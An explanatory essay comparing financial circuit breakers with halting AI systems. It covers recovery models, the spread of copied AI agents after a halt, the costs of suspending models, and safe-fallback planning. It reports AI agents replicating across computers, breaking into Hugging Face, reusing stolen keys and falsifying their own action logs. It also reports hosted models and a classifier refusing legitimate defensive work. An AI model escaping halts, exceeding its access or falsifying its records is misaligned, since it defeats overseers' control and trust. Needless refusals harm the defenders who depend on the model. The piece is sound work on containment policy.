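The flash crash of 2010 was mostly due to a shortage of buyers. By 2:45:28 p.m., according to the study *The Flash Crash*, standing orders to buy E-mini futures had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The mutual fund company's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. After the five-second pause, selling eased and buyers returned.

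FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* points out that the program went on selling until 2:51. Prices were now rising even though the large seller was still active, so the return of buyers must explain much of the recovery.

In October 1987, a few large institutions sold more shares than the market could absorb, but investors also had reasons to value shares less. Long-term interest rates had passed 10 per cent, which made bonds more attractive, and shares were expensive by most traditional measures. The Dow did not regain its August 1987 peak until August 1989. A halt might have reduced the panic, but it could not have lowered interest rates.

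Exchanges first used the market-wide breaker on 27 October 1997. They stopped trading for 30 minutes when the Dow was down 350 points, but it fell further after the halt and ended the day down 554, according to the SEC (1998). It regained 337 of those points the next day.

In March 2020 the bad news was real and kept coming. The S&P 500 finished the four days with halts down 7.6, 9.5, 12 and 5.2 per cent. On the first three of those days, prices tended to bounce when trading resumed, and the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that more single-stock pauses followed sharp rises than sharp falls. But the bounces did not last. The index gained 6 per cent on 17 March, a day without a halt, after the Federal Reserve announced emergency lending and the government backed a stimulus plan.

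Researchers disagree about how much those halts helped. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that share prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the hardest-hit shares. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious sign that the market had been malfunctioning as it neared the threshold. He thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts, Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

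The case for a pause is clearest when somebody has entered an order by mistake, because the price has moved without any change in the company's value. Even sceptics accept halts in that case, according to Bloomberg's *Circuit Breakers*. In most other falls, some sellers know something that buyers don't, so Duffie expects prices to recover only partly, on average.

### A simple model of recovery and regrowth

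Two formulas illustrate why waiting can help in one case and hurt in another. Nobody has fitted them to a real incident.

Suppose a shortage of buyers has pushed a share's price below its value by a gap G₀. If buyers close a constant proportion of the remaining gap each minute, the gap after *t* minutes is

G(t) = G₀ × e^(−kt)

where *k* sets the speed. If half the gap closes every ten minutes, a gap of 10 per cent shrinks to about 3.5 per cent in a 15-minute halt. This assumes that buyers can prepare during the halt as well as they could while trading continued, and that no bad news arrives.

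Now suppose that N₀ copies of an AI program are spreading from computer to computer. A halt stops a share *c* of them, and the number of surviving copies doubles every *d* days. After *t* days the number running is

N(t) = (1 − c) × N₀ × 2^(t/d)

With 1,000 copies and one doubling a day, the survivors return to the original number as follows.

| Share stopped | Copies left | Days until 1,000 are running again |
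|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 50 | 4.3 |
| 99% | 10 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10.0 |

Each tenfold cut in the number of surviving copies gains only another 3.3 days. The last row is the least reliable, because a single copy might crash or lose its machine before it spreads.

Nobody knows how quickly the number of copies would double in practice, because Air and colleagues tested copying only on easy targets they had chosen. If the number doubled every hour, about the time each copy took in those tests, stopping 95 per cent of the copies would gain 4.3 hours instead of 4.3 days.

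The table also assumes that the stopped copies stay off. If the halt ended after 15 minutes and released them, about 1,000 would be running again at once.

### When the survivors would shrink

Surviving copies will not necessarily multiply, because they can run out of computing time, lose a stolen password or be found and deleted. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a model of animal populations to work out when a group of agents would grow and when it would die out.

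In the simplest version, the agents work alone. Suppose each tries once a day to take over more computers, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success adds two agents. The agents then add 20 per cent to the group each day. If defenders remove 10 per cent a day, the group doubles about once a week. If they remove 30 per cent, it halves about once a week. These rates don't depend on the group's size, so a halt that removed most of the agents would not change how fast the rest multiplied or died out.

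Cooperation changes this. If agents share discoveries, a larger group is more likely to succeed in adding members, so there may be a critical size above which the group grows and below which it declines. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka calculate the critical size as

critical size = n × ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p*))^(1/β)

where *n* is the size of a group that somebody has tested, *p* is that group's chance of success, *p\** is the chance at which gains and losses balance, and β measures how much extra members help. In their example, 16 agents have a 10 per cent chance and need 20 per cent. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent. The critical size is then about 463.

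On those numbers, a group of 1,000 agents would grow. A halt that stopped 95 per cent would leave 50, and that group would shrink as long as defenders kept removing agents at the same rate. Even stopping 54 per cent would bring the group below the critical size. An incomplete halt could therefore succeed against agents that depend on one another, though it would fail against the ones in the table above.

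This hopeful result assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a group's chance of success depends only on how many agents are working now, and not on what earlier agents found. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents that remained after the mass stop used keys that others had already stolen. Fifty remaining agents with the notes and passwords of 1,000 might do much better than 50 new ones. The halt could also make defenders slower at removing agents if it switched off AI tools they relied on.

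Crawley and Tanaka do not know whether any current group of agents is near such a threshold. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing larger groups in controlled conditions before using them.

### AI incidents that settle when stopped

Waiting can fix some AI failures, as it can fix a shortage of buyers. Suppose many agents use the same server, and each repeats its request if an answer takes more than a second. A brief slowdown makes the answers late, so the agents send repeats, which slow the server further. Soon it spends most of its time on requests that the agents have already given up on. If every agent stops for a few minutes, the server clears its queue and can handle normal traffic again.

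A pause works here, as it did in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, because the agents' reactions to one another have little lasting effect.

Even so, the agents in the server example still repeat requests too quickly, and the next slowdown could set off the same problem. Engineers would need to make the agents wait longer before repeating a request, and perhaps restart them a few at a time. A pause achieves less when the fault lies inside a single system. If Knight Capital's trading system had been halted automatically in 2012 and restarted after 15 minutes, the old code would still have been on the server and could have begun sending orders again.

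Some loops are harder to recognise. Gruetzemacher describes how AI systems embedded in several kinds of infrastructure could begin to reinforce one another's behaviour. This could be mistaken for a deliberate attack. To help tell the difference, investigators could try restarting a few systems while keeping them cut off from the others. If the behaviour appeared only when they reconnected the systems, the connections would be the likely cause.

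### What to do with the time

Even in markets, people have work to do during a halt. On each of the four days in March 2020 when trading halted, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call before the index reached the threshold. Staff from other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses could join, and the call stayed open until every share was trading again. CME learned of each halt on this call and stopped trading in its own futures by hand about a minute later. It now reopens those futures five minutes before shares, so that traders have a recent price.

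A halt also gives firms time to check whether the people they trade with can pay. After the crash of October 1987, some clearing houses made payments late, and rumours spread about which firms might fail. Waiting gave banks and regulators a chance to find out who owed what, though it did not settle the debts.

This kind of work matters more after an AI halt because the problem will probably not correct itself. Responders need to find out which systems took part and save the evidence, since switching off a machine can erase its memory. They also have to cancel stolen passwords and keys, close the attacker's route in and look for anything left behind. If the system may have reached computers abroad, officials have to ask other governments for help.

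These jobs differ in how long they can wait. A halted agent does nothing while engineers study its records, so the main harm of a slow investigation is that people can't use the service. But copies that escaped the halt keep running. If there are 50 and their number doubles every day, there will be 6,400 after a week of talks with a foreign government. Officials would therefore do better to agree beforehand on whom to call and what each country will shut down.

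Two pauses in 2026 show why it matters what people do during a pause. Anthropic used the suspension of Fable 5 to build a defence against the reported jailbreak. OpenAI resumed its tests in July with a route to the internet still open, and a longer pause would have helped only if its staff had used the time to find that route.

### Cancelling a trade and undoing an agent's work

A halt stops new trades, and exchanges can also reverse some that have already happened. In March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had been reported after the halts began. About 4,400 futures contracts were also traded before CME stopped trading, and CME did not cancel any of those trades.

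A trade is a simple swap, so if it is cancelled, each side just keeps what it had. Exchanges can also correct a mistaken trade by adjusting its price, which leaves the sale in place on fairer terms. After the flash crash, CME Group (2010) called for uniform standards for both price adjustment and cancellation.

Even a simple trade can be hard to undo once other decisions depend on it. During the flash crash, some traders bought cheap E-mini futures and sold shares of companies in the underlying index, so that a gain on one would offset a loss on the other. If an exchange later cancelled one of the share sales, the trader still had the futures contract but had lost part of the protection against a further fall.

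An AI agent's actions are much more varied than stock trades, and no single organisation records them all or can reverse them. If an agent corrupts a shop's database at noon, restoring the previous night's backup removes the agent's changes, but also every genuine order placed that morning. If the agent has ordered goods from a supplier, the shop can cancel before they leave the warehouse. After that, it may have to pay to return them, and the supplier may have turned away another customer. If the agent has sent a customer's address to a stranger, the shop can apologise and offer compensation, but the stranger still knows the address.

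Reversing an agent's work also requires a reliable list of what it did. An exchange keeps its own record of trades, which traders cannot edit. An agent's own record may be incomplete, and some of the agents in the July attack falsified parts of theirs. The shop would do better to rely on records that the agent cannot change, such as those of its bank and suppliers.

Companies can make an agent's actions easier to reverse by deciding beforehand what it may do alone. It could edit a draft freely if the software keeps every earlier version, since the owner could then restore one. It could place an order if the supplier holds it for an hour, so that a halt within that time could still stop it. The agent would have to wait for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

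## Whether a halt is harmless

A short trading halt does little harm to most investors, but it can hurt those who have to buy or sell during it. Market safeguards may have made a bad day worse twice since the flash crash, in the United States in 2015 and in China in 2016.

### Investors who could not trade

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a basket of investments, such as the shares in an index, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Dealers normally keep the fund's price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. On the morning of 24 August 2015, US share prices were falling fast, and safeguards against sudden falls delayed the start of trading in many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly half of ETFs' investments started trading late. Dealers could not be sure what the baskets were worth, and almost a fifth of ETFs fell by 20 per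 cent or more.

Sharp price moves on 24 August 2015 set off 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which were ETFs, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Some of the halts delayed the recovery, because price bands limit rises as well as falls. About 60 per cent of the halts came while prices were climbing back from their lows, according to Nadig's *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (2015).

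Clients of the financial adviser Theodore Feight lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. Their stop orders were meant to sell after a 15 per cent fall, but prices were dropping so quickly that the orders sold at about 30 per cent down. Most prices had recovered by midday, but these investors had already sold.

The safeguards probably contributed to such losses, but they weren't the only cause. The price of a large ETF that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time. Choi and Gilbert, lawyers at a trade association for investment funds, blamed part of the unpredictability on exchanges reopening halted securities in different ways, and called for a single procedure.

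China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 1 January 2016, a 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move ended trading for the day. On 4 January the index reached the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index reached the second threshold about a minute after trading resumed, and the market closed for the day at 9:58 a.m. after roughly 13 minutes of trading.

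The regulator withdrew the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Investors complained that the thresholds were too low and too close together. China's thresholds were two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two US thresholds.

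Economists call the rush to trade before a halt the magnet effect. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, looks for it in second-by-second prices of Chinese share futures. As the index neared the threshold for a halt, prices were no more likely to fall than before, but sudden jumps became more likely. Jumps did not become more likely during a comparable fall before the circuit breaker existed. Demand for immediate trades rose near the threshold, but the supply of standing orders did not. The sample contains only two days with halts, and other economists have found no magnet effect in the same episode.

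*Critical Market Crashes* notes that a halt also stops people from selling when they need to. Suppose an investor wants to sell 1,000 shares at $93 to repay a loan, but a halt ends trading for the day before the sale goes through. If the price opens at $85 the next morning, the investor is $8,000 worse off. Whoever would have bought at $93 is $8,000 better off, so the halt has mostly moved a loss from one person to another. The harm spreads further if the investor can't repay the loan.

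Stopping an AI service is different because the work it would have done remains undone. A competitor may gain some customers, but the time an engineer loses does not go to anyone else.

### What people lost in June 2026

When the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the cut-off was abrupt. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 p.m. New York time on 12 June but not at 9:59, about four and a half hours after the government's letter reached Anthropic. The error message told users to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that its other models would keep working.

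Some customers did not have to do anything when the suspension began. According to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026), the company, which sells software for managing website content, automatically moved its customers' AI agents to Opus 4.8. After the suspension ended, those agents stayed on the older model until customers switched them back. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before it was suspended, so few businesses had time to build anything that depended on it.

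A business could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it, if its software automatically adopted the newest model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for software that did this. It also warned that switching models might require new checks on data handling, promises to customers and compliance with industry rules. The firm did not estimate how many companies had needed such checks.

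Outside researchers also lost access, so they could not test Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic announced a programme for reporting new jailbreaks, but researchers could not look for any in Fable 5 until the model returned.

The loudest complaints came from people who defend computer systems. Security executives and researchers wrote in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). The letter reached 126 signatures. Defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do, analyse malicious software and write rules for detecting attacks (The Next Web, *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*).

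But the same letter said that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could do the work that had alarmed the government. If so, defenders could have used those models for that work too. In SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, called the letter's statements contradictory. He also pointed out that most defenders had never been able to use Mythos. Only about 200 organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give defenders access to it.

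Those organisations probably lost the most, because Mythos 5 was better at finding flaws than any substitute. Although the loss of access is well documented, neither Axios nor SC Media identified an attack that succeeded, or a flaw that went unrepaired, because of the suspension. Damage to security is plausible but has not been measured.

One harm continued after the models came back. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read the Amazon researchers' paper that led to the order. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but agreed to "fix this code". Defenders ask for fixes every day, so she argues that blocking this request would make the model worse at repairing code.

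Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique anyway. It also blocks more harmless coding requests, and sends all blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* says that routine repairs suffer as a result. Anthropic did not say how often the classifier blocks harmless requests, so the extent of the problem is unknown.

A similar suspension would probably do more harm now. Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 software flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Other models might have found many of them, but a programme of that size is still harder to interrupt than one that has just received a new model. Each week of suspension would give attackers who use other models another week to find flaws before the programme does.

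### A refusal in the middle of an attack

Hugging Face lost the use of hosted AI during an emergency in July. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts had helped detect a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The responders then wanted to use AI to work out what the intruders had done from the log of their actions.

The responders first tried hosted models. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The responders then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. According to Hugging Face, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the passwords in the log from leaving the company.

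This was a refusal, not a halt. The hosted models were still running and available to other customers, and they would probably have answered Hugging Face's questions on other subjects. A halt blocks all requests, including harmless ones, however they are worded.

For the responders, though, the result was much the same, since they could not use the tool when they needed it. If OpenAI had shut down all its hosted models to stop the agents, it would also have cut off any company using those models to investigate an attack.

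Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a capable model they can run on their own machines before an incident. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, but the company's experience supports his claim.

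The refusals also changed the political argument. David Sacks had defended the June restrictions on Anthropic, but later cited the refusals as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely.

Few organisations are as well prepared as Hugging Face, which employs AI specialists and has its own computing hardware. A small hospital might have neither, but it could pay a specialist firm to keep a model ready, as long as the firm did not depend on the same hosted service. That model would keep working during a halt, and so would any copy that an attacker had.

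### How the cost grows

Suspending one account inconveniences one customer, while a power cut affects water pumps, traffic lights and the computers that responders need. Each broader halt may stop a few more harmful agents, but the harm to other people grows much faster.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose an alarm suggests that AI agents are attacking several companies and could do $200 million of damage. Officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that the alarm is real. If *p* is that chance, *s* the share of the damage a halt would prevent, *L* the possible damage and *C* the cost of the halt, then

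expected gain = *p* × *s* × *L* − *C*

The last column shows how likely a real attack would have to be for each halt to break even.

| What stops for a day | Cost of the halt | Damage prevented | Expected gain | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | $10,000 | 50% | $9.99 million | 0.01% |
| One data centre | $5 million | 80% | $11 million | 3.1% |
| A regional network | $500 million | 90% | −$482 million | None |
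| A regional power grid | $5 billion | 95% | −$4.98 billion | None |

Closing the data centre is the best choice here. The two widest halts would be a mistake even if the attack were certain, because they would cost more than the most damage the attack could do. If the possible damage were $200 billion, shutting down the network would be best, with an expected gain of $17.5 billion. The power cut would still be worse than closing the data centre.

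If only one alarm in 25 is real, the expected gain from closing the data centre drops to $1.4 million, while suspending the account still gains about $4 million. A responder who often gets false alarms should therefore start with the narrower halt, unless waiting to widen it would let the attack spread.

The calculation leaves out how people react. The other customers in the data centre would notice all 24 needless closures a year, but they might never learn what damage the twenty-fifth prevented. They would probably press for a less sensitive alarm, and the staff might start to ignore the existing one.

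China's experience suggests that a badly designed circuit breaker can discredit the idea of having one at all. Its halts responded to real price falls, but the regulator's new chief later said the country would not be ready to bring circuit breakers back "for years", according to Bloomberg.

People can tolerate many more mistakes from a narrow control. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. Each mistake affects one request, and Opus 4.8 can usually answer it instead. A trigger that closed a data centre at the same level of suspicion would soon become intolerable.

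### Reducing the cost

A provider can slow its service instead of stopping it. Suppose hospitals and emergency services normally use 10 per cent of a provider's capacity, and the provider cuts total capacity by 80 per cent. It could still serve those customers in full and give everyone else about a ninth of their usual service. An attack that needed an hour of the model's work would then take nine hours, which gives responders more time. Slowing the model helps much less against an agent that already has a stolen password and needs only one more command to use it.

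Exempting critical users from a halt would protect the people with the most to lose. The government exempted some users of Mythos 5 late in the June suspension. In October, Anthropic gave more vetted security teams access to models with reduced safeguards. The European Union has pushed for guaranteed access to Mythos for its own defenders.

Exemptions make sense when the danger comes from people misusing a model. They are much riskier when the model itself is misbehaving, because a hospital or power company is one of the worst places to leave it running. Attackers could also use a list of exempt users to choose which accounts to steal. Somebody has to draw up the list in advance, since a provider can't check thousands of urgent exemption requests during an attack.

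The third option is to replace the halted model with something safer. A proposal called "safe fallback" would have regulators require AI providers to keep a tested plan for moving important work to an older, weaker model that they trust more, or to a system without AI. Hospitals already have to keep backup power for similar reasons.

For example, a company might use a hosted model to watch its network for intruders. If the provider learned that copies of the model were secretly working together on an attack, it would send the company's requests to an older model, using instructions already adapted for that model. The company would call in human analysts because the older model is weaker. It would return to the newer model only after engineers had found and fixed the problem.

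A fallback makes it easier to act on weak evidence. In the data centre example, if the other customers could move their work elsewhere at once, closing the site might cost $1 million instead of $5 million. The halt would then break even at a 0.6 per cent chance of a real attack instead of 3.1 per cent.

Anthropic and Cosmic used a simple version of this in June by directing customers to Opus 4.8. It worked, but the conditions were easy because many customers had been using older models only days earlier. If customers had spent a year building around a new model, the old one might no longer do what they need.

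The replacement also has to be free of the problem that caused the halt. Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws that had led to the June order, so it would have been a poor fallback if those flaws had posed a grave danger. If a whole data centre or provider has to stop, an older model on the same machines stops too. A hospital would then need a model from another provider, a model running on its own machines, or staff who can still do the work themselves.

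Companies can find many of these problems by practising for a halt. A hospital could switch to its fallback for a quiet hour each month and record which tasks staff could not complete. It might learn before an attack, for example, that nobody can check drug doses without the hosted model.
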